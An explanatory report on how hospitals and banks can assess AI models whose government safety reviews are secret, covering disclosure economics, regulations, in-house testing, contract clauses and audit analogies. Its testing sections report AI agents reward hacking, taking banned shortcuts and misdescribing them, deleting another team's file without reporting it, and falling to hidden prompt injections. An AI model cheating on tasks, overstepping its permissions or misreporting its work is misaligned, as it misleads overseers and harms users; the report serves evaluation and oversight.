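National security testers mostly check whether users could turn the model to attacks, such as breaking into a network or making a weapon. A hospital is more likely to be harmed by the model than to misuse it. It needs to know whether the model will make up a drug dose, reveal one patient's records to another, or fail under heavy use.

A model could do very well on one set of questions and badly on the other. For example, a model that is bad at hacking might still write dangerous letters. The Amazon report was about what a user could get Fable to do to other people's software, and the public accounts of it give no reason to think that Fable wrote worse letters than other models.

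Some findings matter to both groups. An intelligence agency and a hospital should both worry if a hostile email can take control of a model, and CAISI found a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT Agent. But even a relevant test may not match the buyer's set-up. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that no evaluation can represent every product configuration or real-world workflow. The hospital's vendor has added its own instructions, connected the model to patient records and perhaps chosen a cheaper version. Each of these choices can cause errors that the government's testers could not have seen.

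Privacy depends even more on matters outside the model, such as who stores the letters and for how long. Government interest in safeguards can conflict with privacy. Anthropic admitted that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days had "real costs" for it with customers. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model with a shorter retention period despite a worse record on jailbreaks, provided the model did its job safely.

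### Is silence bad news?

A buyer who can't read a finding may still try to learn something from the vendor's silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out when this makes sense, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Both considered sellers who know how good their product is and can keep quiet about it but can't get away with lying.

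Suppose five vendors have models that scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a government review, where 5 is best. If none of them publishes its score, buyers value each model at the average, 3. The vendors with a 4 and a 5 then gain by publishing. Buyers now know that the silent models scored 1, 2 or 3, so they value those at 2, and the vendor with the 3 publishes as well. Buyers then value the remaining two at 1.5, so the vendor with the 2 publishes too. Only the vendor with the 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

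This chain, which economists call unravelling, works only if every vendor knows its score, can prove it cheaply and is free to publish it, and if buyers know that vendors can do so. Government reviews of AI models may meet none of these conditions. For example, a reseller may never have seen the result, and a developer may have promised not to reveal it.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains why investors may not assume the worst when a company's manager stays silent. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has received any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Investors still mark the company down, because they know that some silent managers are hiding something. AI vendors bound to secrecy have the same effect on buyers as the managers with no news have on investors. They would keep quiet whatever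 the result of a review, so vendors that could speak but would rather not can pass for them.

Suppose the government reviews 100 models and makes a serious finding about 30 of them. Each vendor knows its own result. A share of the vendors, *f*, is allowed to disclose their results, and this permission doesn't depend on what the results are. Vendors with permission publish clean results and withhold serious findings.

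If half the vendors are free to publish their results, 35 of the 70 with clean results do so. The other 35 have to stay silent, and all 30 with serious findings also stay silent, by choice or obligation. The chance that a silent vendor has a serious finding is therefore 30 in 65, or 46%. If *f* is the share of vendors free to publish, the chance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7(1 − *f*)).

| Share of vendors free to speak | Silent vendors out of 100 | Chance that a silent vendor has a serious finding |
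|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| Half | 65 | 46% |
| Nine in ten | 37 | 81% |
| All | 30 | 100% |

If no vendor may disclose its results, a vendor's silence doesn't change the buyer's initial estimate of 30%. Grossman and Milgrom's prediction that buyers will infer the worst from silence applies when all vendors are free to disclose. Even if nine in ten are free, the buyer's estimate is noticeably lower than it would be if all were.

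A real buyer doesn't know which part of this table applies to it, because the testing agreements and the August framework are secret. Publishing those rules would help buyers even if every finding stayed secret. The hospital would have good reason to worry about its vendor's silence if the rules allowed disclosure, but not if they forbade it.

Buyers can also learn from what a vendor's competitors publish. Suppose one rule covers every vendor, and the buyer thinks it equally likely to allow or forbid disclosure. Considered alone, a silent vendor again has a 46% chance of a serious finding. If a rival then publishes a clean result, the buyer learns that the rule allows disclosure, and the figure for the silent vendor rises to 100%. Real agreements may differ from company to company, so the increase should be smaller in practice. Anthropic's sentence about CAISI's good opinion of Fable is weak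 evidence of this kind, because it shows that one favourable judgement reached the public, but not that OpenAI or Google could have published the same.

### What would change these numbers?

The result depends heavily on the 30% starting figure. If only 5% of models had serious findings and half the vendors were free to speak, there would be a 9.5% chance that a silent vendor's model had one. Nobody outside government can estimate the rate for recent American models, and it depends on what the evaluators call serious.

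The example also assumes that good and bad results are equally likely to be kept secret. Officials might be more likely to classify a serious finding, because it could help an attacker. Suppose that half of the 100 vendors are free to publish, as before, but that all 30 with serious findings are in the other half. The 50 free vendors then publish clean results, and the 50 silent vendors include 30 with serious findings and 20 with clean results. The chance that a silent vendor has a serious finding rises from 46% to 60%.

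Vendors sometimes publish bad results too, especially after a repair, as OpenAI did with the ChatGPT Agent flaws. If 10 of the 15 vendors who are free to reveal serious findings did the same, the silent group would shrink to 55 vendors, 20 of them with serious findings, and the chance that a silent vendor has serious findings would fall to 36%. A hospital should therefore be careful about punishing a vendor for admitting to a flaw it has fixed. If enough buyers punish such admissions, vendors will go back to publishing only good news.

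A vendor's policy of never discussing reviews makes its silence less informative, as a legal ban would, but only if the vendor also stays silent about favorable reviews. Buyers can't easily check whether it does.

If the reseller of the letter program doesn't know what the government found, the hospital can't infer anything about the finding from the reseller's silence and should keep its estimate at 30%. The same applies if the government never reviewed the model, as long as unreviewed models have as many problems as reviewed ones. The hospital therefore needs to find out whether the model was reviewed and whether the vendor knows the result before it draws conclusions from silence.

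People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In a laboratory game that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin describe in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or keep quiet, and the other had to guess it. When the first player kept quiet, the guesses were too high on average. Vendors with bad results may therefore lose less by keeping quiet than Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts.

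### Does release after a review mean that the model is safe?

Buyers may also reason that any serious problem has probably been fixed, because the government reviewed the model and the developer still released it. A second invented example suggests how much buyers can rely on that reasoning.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a certain flaw. Reviewers detect it in 60 of them, and developers repair 48 of those. If the developers then release all 1,000 models, 52 still have the flaw, including 40 that reviewers missed and 12 that developers failed to repair. A buyer's risk of getting a flawed model has fallen from 10% to 5.2%.

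Buyers get this benefit without reading the findings, but only if the review looked for the flaw. If the reviewers tested only for cyberattacks and the flaw is that the models invent drug doses, all 100 flawed models go on sale and the risk stays at 10%.

If developers held back every model with a known, unrepaired flaw, the 12 failed repairs would never reach customers and the risk would fall to about 4%. The published order doesn't require this. The risk would be higher than 5.2% if the developer changed the model again after the review, or if the repair stopped only the exact attack the testers used. For instance, Anthropic's figure of more than 99% is the new classifier's success rate against the technique in the Amazon report, and doesn't show how well it would work against other techniques.

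Repairs can also cause problems. In the example, a repaired model counts as a good one, but Fable's new classifier also blocked some harmless requests. For a company that bought Fable to debug its software, the review may have removed a risk that mattered mainly to other people and made the product worse at debugging.

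## How can a buyer check a model without the findings?

American bank regulators' *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023) covers suppliers that may not "be permitted to share" what a bank asks for. Under the guidance, a bank that can't get the information should write down the gap, work out what risk it leaves and look for ways to reduce that risk. The bank might find other evidence, add its own controls or monitoring, or choose a different supplier.

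A bank may buy a model without being able to read the government's review of it, but it can't count that review as one of its own checks. A bank that uses someone else's assessment should consider how capable the assessor is, how the work relates to the bank's planned use, and what it risks by relying on it. It can't do that properly without seeing the report. The bank also remains responsible for safety and legal compliance, whoever did the checking.

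The non-binding 2023 guidance was still in effect in early December 2026, but regulators plan to rescind it once they finalize a replacement, which would also be non-binding. They proposed the new version on 11 September and are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The law firm summary *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that under the new version, a bank could decide that other factors make up for missing information, and examiners would consider its "reasonable judgment". Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking work.

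The new version might make it easier for a bank to buy a model but harder to question the vendor, because it drops the detailed lists of what to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors. Banks use the detail in the 2023 text as leverage when they ask suppliers for documents, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026). The association wrote the paper with three other industry groups after a roundtable of banks, officials and technology companies, including Anthropic. The paper also reports that banks often lack the bargaining power to get information, audit rights or contract protections from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, but regulators have also complained about some suppliers. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports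 their view that the companies running banks' core systems sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence.

In April, regulators revised their separate guidance for banks on the risks of using models. ABA Banking Journal (2026) noted that it discusses vendor products but sets no enforceable standards. The guidance doesn't help much here, because the revision left out generative AI and AI agents.

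The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter and binding. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025, and a model rented over the internet would normally count as a technology service it covers. A firm must assess a supplier before signing and remains fully responsible for its own compliance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm and its regulators inspect and audit the supplier, although the two sides can agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Under a supplementary 2024 regulation, the firm may use the supplier's certificates and audit reports for these functions but can't rely on them alone over time.

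A European bank therefore can't satisfy DORA by citing a CAISI review it has never read. If it can't find enough other evidence that the supplier is suitable, it shouldn't sign the contract. Some people at the American roundtable thought DORA's requirements were excessive, especially those about subcontractors. An AI developer is usually a subcontractor when a bank buys from a software company.

Neither set of rules covers hospitals. American health privacy law requires a hospital to assess the risks to its electronic patient records and to sign a contract with any vendor that handles them. But a vendor that protects records well can still sell a program that writes dangerous letters. A hospital could sensibly copy the banks' procedure.

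### Testing the buyer's own set-up

The best evidence about a particular use comes from trying it. A hospital can run a few hundred old cases through the exact program it means to buy, with the instructions and connections it would use, and ask clinicians to mark the results. This can catch mistakes that come from the combination of model, instructions and records, which outside testers never see.

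A small test can't rule out rare mistakes. If the program makes no serious mistakes in 300 letters, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of letters tested.) A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a week could still be sending up to ten with serious mistakes. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, it would need to test 3,000 letters without finding a serious mistake.

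Testers also have to keep the answers away from the model. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in real use. For example, a program being tested on writing discharge letters might find the doctor's original letter in the patient's records and copy it. The hospital would then learn almost nothing about how well the program writes letters, even if the results were excellent, so it should remove the old letters from the test records first.

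Buyers can also use testing to make the set-up safer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a conference paper, measured how often AI agents exploit loopholes instead of doing their tasks properly. Simple changes to the agents' working environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed as many tasks. A hospital could similarly prevent the program from marking its own letters as checked. The paper also found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones, so a test that uses only easy letters may understate the risk.

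A buyer's own tests are least reliable for judging how a model will handle skilled attackers. Hospital staff can test a model by hiding an instruction in a fake referral letter, but they usually won't have the time or expertise of a government red team, and a determined attacker may find something they missed.

### Gray Swan's public results

Outside specialists can supply some of that expertise, and their published tests let a buyer compare more models than it could try itself. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

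Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and each score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan keeps the test items private. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

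| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to these scores, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A vendor could therefore change the risk a great deal by switching to another model from the same developer. Small differences between scores mean less because the scores are uncertain. Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus 5.5 (a 95% range or similar) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's score, and Neon's score has its own margin of error.

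The ranking changes on another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, which measures how well models resist instructions hidden in outside material. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, 2.3%, and the Claude models did nearly as well. The chance was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both open-weight models. A bank whose program reads emails from strangers should probably give these figures more weight than the cheating scores.

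Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes its data, and these ties don't show that its results are wrong, but a second source is worth checking when OpenAI's models rank first.

The UK AI Security Institute has also published results on cheating in its cyber tests. All five models it studied took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about the shortcuts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, so a hospital shouldn't rely on asking a model whether it followed the rules. The institute used an AI monitor to detect the cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the monitor may have missed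 some cases, which would make the true rates higher.

Neither organisation tested the buyer's instructions, data or staff. A hospital can use a published score to help decide which products to try, but not to predict how often one of them will get a dose wrong.

### What developers, auditors and vendors can add

A system card can describe tests that no buyer could run, such as attacks on a model without its safeguards. But the developer chooses what to test and what to report, and many of the tests have little to do with everyday work. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic acknowledged that its 2025 tests of how models behave in difficult situations used simulations "rather than ordinary use cases". Such tests can expose rare and dangerous behaviour, but a model that does well on them may still make mistakes in routine work,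 such as misreading a prescription.

Outside audits are more independent than system cards, but so far they usually give a buyer less detail about its own use. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will see safety information that the company can't publish and will publish the results of its own risk assessments. Customers will therefore get a conclusion based on evidence they can't read, which is more than the American government now gives them. But the assessments cover the dangers of building powerful models, so a hospital would learn little from them about its letters.

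There are also doubts about how good these audits can be. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported concerns about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, made the more basic objection that auditors need a clear claim to check, and AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that they could confirm or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

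Audits of ordinary business controls are more established. A System and Organization Controls (SOC) report might cover who can open customers' data and how the supplier handles a security breach, which could answer many of a hospital's privacy questions. Under the 2023 bank guidance, a buyer should check that the report's scope is relevant to the service it is buying.

Vendor questionnaires are the weakest evidence, because the vendor writes the answers and may not know much about the model. They can still reveal things that testing won't, such as a planned change or a fault the vendor has already seen at another hospital. Written answers also give the buyer a record to rely on if a claim turns out to be misleading.

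### Four questions a vendor can usually answer

A question such as "What did the government find?" invites a refusal. These four ask for facts about the product instead:

- Which exact model version and safeguards would we use, and did a government body review that version?
- What has changed in the model or its safeguards since the review?
- Do you know of any unresolved issue that could seriously affect the use described in our contract?
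- Does a duty of secrecy limit any of these answers?

If the vendor can't confirm that a review took place, it can still name the version on sale and list the dates of recent changes. The buyer can compare these with the system card and any review that has become public.

The question about unresolved issues works best when the buyer describes precisely how it will use the model. A vendor can answer, "Yes, don't let the program open attachments from outside the hospital," without revealing who discovered the problem. If the vendor knows of the problem only from a classified briefing, it may have to decline to answer, but it can't honestly say "no".

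Some vendors won't be able to say whether secrecy limits their answers, and others will refuse to say as a matter of policy. The buyer should record either case as a gap in its evidence, not as a bad result. It helps to send every bidder the same written questions and to ask resellers to forward them to the developer. "We don't know" is also a useful answer, because the buyer then knows to draw no conclusions from that vendor's silence.

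### Contract terms

A contract can settle what the vendor must tell the customer and who pays if something goes wrong, though it can't release secret information. The wording below is a starting point for the buyer's lawyers.

The vendor can begin with a statement about what it knows:

> The people named in Schedule 1 have asked the Developer in writing and know of no unresolved defect in the Service that is likely to cause serious harm in the Contracted Use.

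Vendors may accept this more readily than a promise that the product has no defects. They will probably resist having to ask the developer, which may not reply, and try to keep the list of named people short. A buyer should want engineers on the list, because otherwise the vendor could name only salespeople who have heard nothing. A developer has a fair reason to leave out staff with security clearances, because they may be unable to explain their answers to the developer's own lawyers.

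Next comes an exception for information that the vendor can't lawfully share:

> The Vendor need not disclose information if a law or a confidentiality duty owed to a government forbids disclosure. The Vendor must not make any statement that it knows is misleading in light of that information.

The vendor will probably try to extend the exception to everything it holds in confidence, including documents from the developer. That would let it avoid most awkward questions by signing private nondisclosure agreements. A reseller must honour its agreement with the developer, so a fair compromise would require it to ask the developer for permission to disclose the information before refusing to answer.

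The buyer will also want to know when the vendor is using the exception:

> Where lawful, the Vendor will state every three months whether it is withholding information under this exception, without describing that information.

Vendors may resist this term more than the exception, because customers will take a "yes" as bad news. The fixed dates help, since a notice sent the day after a government test would reveal much more. The exception should also cover favourable findings, so that a "yes" doesn't always mean a problem. But a testing agreement might forbid the notice, and because the term requires one only "where lawful", a buyer can't be reassured by not receiving it.

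Changes to the product need a separate term:

> The Vendor will give 30 days' notice before any change to the model or its safeguards that could materially affect the Contracted Use. For an urgent security fix, it will give notice as soon as it can.

A reseller may object that the developer changes the model without warning. Developers will also want to make security fixes quickly, which customers should want too. The buyer could accept a shorter notice period in return for the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The buyer should also make clear that sending some requests to a different model counts as a change. Anthropic's new safeguards sent some requests to a different model when Fable 5 returned.

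Suspension and exit rights protect a buyer that no longer trusts the product or can no longer get it:

> The Customer may suspend the Service, without paying fees, if it reasonably believes that the Service puts patients at risk. If it cannot safely use the Service for 30 days, for any reason, it may end the contract and recover its data and prepaid fees.

The phrase "for any reason" would cover a government order like the one behind the June 2026 withdrawals. Vendors will probably object that they must keep paying the developer or cloud host, and that a customer could invent a safety concern to escape a bad deal. They may offer a replacement model instead. A hospital could accept that if it has time to test the replacement and can still end the contract if the tests go badly.

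The last term divides the losses:

> The Vendor will pay the Customer's direct losses from a material defect in the Service, up to three times the annual fees, whether or not it knew of the defect or could lawfully disclose it.

A small software company will probably resist this clause the most and offer a much lower limit. It doesn't control the model, may not be able to recover the money from the developer, and could go bankrupt after one serious accident. The clause's final words are worth insisting on because they mean the hospital doesn't have to prove what the vendor knew, which might depend on evidence that no court can examine.

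Few buyers will get all six terms. A hospital with little bargaining power should usually prioritize notice of changes and the right to leave over a higher limit on damages, because the first two can prevent harm to patients.

### Choosing a model for patient messages

A hypothetical hospital group receives 1,000 messages a day through its patient website, and about 50 of them describe symptoms that may need urgent care. The group wants a program to draft replies, which nurses will check before sending.

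Three vendors bid. The group has time to test only two products, so it chooses them using public evidence. It gives little weight to chemical weapons scores and more to resistance to hidden instructions, because anyone with a patient account can write to the program. Vendor C uses an open-weight model that did very badly on that measure. The group drops C, even though hosting the model on its own computers would have kept the messages in-house.

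The group then tests products A and B on old messages, with names and other identifying details removed. Nurses mark the drafts without knowing which product wrote them.

| Test | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 300 routine messages | 3 | 3 |
| Urgent symptoms missed in 400 messages | 4 | 22 |
| Hidden instructions obeyed in 150 messages | 9 | 1 |

Product A misses 1% of urgent symptoms and Product B misses 5.5%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% ranges don't overlap (roughly 0.3% to 2.5% for A and 3.5% to 8% for B). With 50 urgent messages a day, A would write about one dangerous draft every two days and B would write nearly three a day. If nurses catch nine out of ten, a dangerous draft would reach a patient about every 20 days with A and about every four days with B.

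Even A's rate is too high, so the group decides to send messages mentioning chest pain, trouble breathing and similar symptoms straight to a nurse, without a draft. It also asks vendor A to protect the program against hidden instructions. The vendor stops the program from opening links or reading anyone's records but the sender's. In a test of 150 new attacks, the program follows the hidden instructions in one.

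Both vendors answer the four questions. Vendor A forwards them to the developer, which replies that a government body reviewed an earlier version of the model and that the model has changed since. The developer says it knows of no unresolved issue with drafting replies for nurses to check, but it won't discuss whether secrecy limits its answer. Vendor B doesn't know whether anyone reviewed its model. The group gives A no extra credit for the review, because it can't tell what the reviewers looked for, and doesn't mark B down for not knowing. It records what it couldn't learn about each product and chooses A based on the group's own tests.

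In the contract, vendor A accepts the statement of knowledge, the notice of changes and the exit rights. It refuses the quarterly notice about secrecy and limits its liability to one year's fees. The group can accept these terms because its nurses can go back to writing replies themselves at short notice.

The group starts with a six-week trial at one clinic and secretly adds some known bad drafts to the nurses' queue, removing them before they reach patients. The earlier estimate assumed that nurses would catch nine in ten. If tired nurses catch only half, one of A's dangerous drafts would get through about every four days, roughly as often as one of B's would with careful nurses. The group would then have to give the nurses more time or abandon the program. If the trial goes well, the group will expand the program to other clinics and rerun all 850 test messages whenever the vendor changes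 the model.

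## How do other industries let customers rely on inspections they cannot read?

The hospital group gave vendor A no credit for a government review because it couldn't tell what the reviewers had looked for. Banks, federal agencies and buyers of security hardware have similar trouble with their suppliers and have found several ways to share part of a confidential inspection.

### Bank examinations

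A bank's examination report belongs to the regulator that wrote it, even when the bank holds a copy. The bank can show it to its own lawyers and auditors, but under current Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rules it generally needs permission to show it to outsiders. According to Dailey in Bank Director, the bank must apply in writing and show good cause, and the FDIC replies within 20 working days.

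The FDIC proposed loosening this rule in June 2026, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed on 3 August. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), banks could generally share their results with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) notes that the OCC's version would require service providers to be in the United States and sign a confidentiality agreement. Ordinary depositors still wouldn't see the results. They have less need to than a hospital that buys an AI model, because deposit insurance repays them up to $250,000 if the examiners miss a problem and the bank fails, and the hospital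 has no such insurance.

Different rules cover the technology companies that banks depend on. Since 1962, federal law has let bank regulators examine these suppliers' services as if the bank were doing the work itself. Regulators carried out 173 such examinations from 2020 to 2023, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025). Examiners rate each supplier from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). If the overall rating is 4 or 5, regulators send the report to the banks that use the supplier; otherwise, a bank has to ask for it. Regulators remind recipients that the report is confidential, according to their handbook page *ROE Distribution*.

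A bank can get a report only if it has a contract with the supplier or can show that it had one at the time of the examination. A bank therefore can't read the report while it is choosing a supplier, when the report would be most useful.

Reports also arrive late. Two trade associations told the FDIC Office of Inspector General that banks struggled to get the reports and that they were out of date by the time they arrived. The FDIC has since told its regional offices to try to answer requests within 45 days. The inspector general couldn't determine whether the programme was effective, because the FDIC had set no measurable goals for it. In May 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association and its partners still listed information-sharing among the longer-term problems.

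The arrangement gives customers a government's findings about a supplier, including bad ones, without needing the supplier's consent. It works partly because the regulators also supervise the banks and can punish them for leaks. CAISI has no such power over hospitals and no list of the hospitals that use a given model.

### Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in passports. The manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to test the product. The laboratory writes a detailed technical report, which stays confidential between the laboratory, the manufacturer and a national certification body. The public gets a shorter report and a "security target", a document that specifies the exact version, the security functions tested and the threats the product should withstand.

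The NSA classifies its cyber assessments of AI models, but it also runs the national scheme in the United States, so it already oversees public security reports on commercial products.

Smart card manufacturers often build on a chip that another company made and had certified. The laboratory testing the card can get a special version of the chip's confidential report to check that the card uses the chip safely. A tester of the hospital's discharge-letter program could use a similar document about the AI model behind it.

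The public documents can mislead buyers who don't read them closely. Windows 2000 earned a fairly high-level certificate in 2002, but its security target was written for well-managed users who weren't hostile, which was unrealistic for computers connected to the internet. Certificates also apply to only one version, so a customer who installs a security patch may be running software the laboratory didn't test.

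The confidential report can also miss a flaw, so customers might not learn of it even if they could read the report. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab showed how someone with physical access to certain Infineon security chips could extract their secret keys. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels.

### FedRAMP files

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews cloud services for US government agencies. Agencies that agree to protect a product's security file can read it before deciding whether to use the product, so they don't each have to repeat the whole review. The public can't read the files. When the news organisation ProPublica asked Microsoft for documents the company had submitted, Microsoft refused, citing the security risk of publishing them.

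ProPublica also investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. By October 2023, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but they still lacked diagrams showing where the service encrypted data. They ended the review. A new team restarted it in 2024, reviewed only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the package's overall security.

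FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. In a cover report, FedRAMP warned of unknown risks and told agencies to study the file carefully. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible.

Cloud companies choose and pay the outside firms that assess them for FedRAMP. The programme encouraged these firms to tell FedRAMP staff privately about problems they wouldn't put in their official reports. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors of GCC High, Coalfire and Kratos, had done so. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, denied that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest. But if assessors left their most serious doubts out of the official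 report, even an agency with access to the full file wouldn't have seen them.

ProPublica noted that many agencies also lack the staff to study the files properly. A small hospital would have the same problem with a long technical report on a model.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is an American accounting standard for auditing how a company protects the data it handles. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

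Customers usually have to sign an NDA to read the report. It includes the auditor's opinion, each test and any failures. It also lists what customers must do themselves for the controls to work, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The company can also publish a SOC 3 report, a short version without the test details.

Because the audited company pays the auditor and decides which services to include, a report can be accurate but leave out what a buyer cares about. The company can also "carve out" its own suppliers, which excludes their controls from the audit. A software vendor could show the hospital a clean SOC 2 report that excludes the model writing the letters. Even a report that covers the relevant systems doesn't guarantee they are secure. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had SOC 2 reports when intruders entered its customer-support system in 2023 and stole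 files that let them hijack some customers' sessions.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Researchers who privately report a flaw to a software maker usually limit how long they will keep it secret. Google's Project Zero team normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University usually waits 45 days before publishing.

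In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists without giving the details. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and product, the date of the report and the deadline. This lets customers know that a repair should be coming while giving attackers little help.

Fixed deadlines sometimes expire too early. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft released the patch. Long secrecy can be unfair to smaller companies. Researchers told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in mid-2017. Some large technology companies had months to prepare, but many smaller cloud hosts found out when the public did, in January 2018. The community bank outside the trusted-partner scheme is in a similar position to those smaller hosts.

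Secrecy with no deadline can be worse. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Unknown thieves published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017, and a month later criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the health service was also to blame for updating its systems slowly.

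### What would work for AI models?

These arrangements work best when a product stays the same for months and its weaknesses mainly endanger its users. AI models often change sooner than that, and their weaknesses often endanger other people too.

A developer can change a model's risks without changing the model itself, by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this "configuration drift", and it can make an earlier result misleading within days. They propose that each audit conclusion specify the version and settings it depends on, and lapse when something important changes. A SOC 2 report that looks back over a year would be a poor template for this. The security target is more useful, because a buyer can compare it with the product on sale.

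Confidential sharing with customers suits findings about hijacking or data leaks much better than details of misuse. A bank that learns its payment processor has weak passwords can press for a repair or leave. But a hospital that learns a model helps people grow pathogens can do almost nothing to protect the likely victims, and a leak from any one of thousands of customers could help an attacker.

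### Proposals for independent audits

Private auditors could examine what customers can't and publish a conclusion. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies business customers, insurers and investors as groups that could demand audits without waiting for a law.

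Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
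| 2, moderate | Spend months on systems, internal records and staff interviews, and repeat some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Monitor the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
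| 4, very high | Add hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text. A typical level 1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A buyer could understand that conclusion but would learn little from it about the developer's other models or about discharge letters.

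*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 as the first state law to require audits of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, yearly audits begin in January 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

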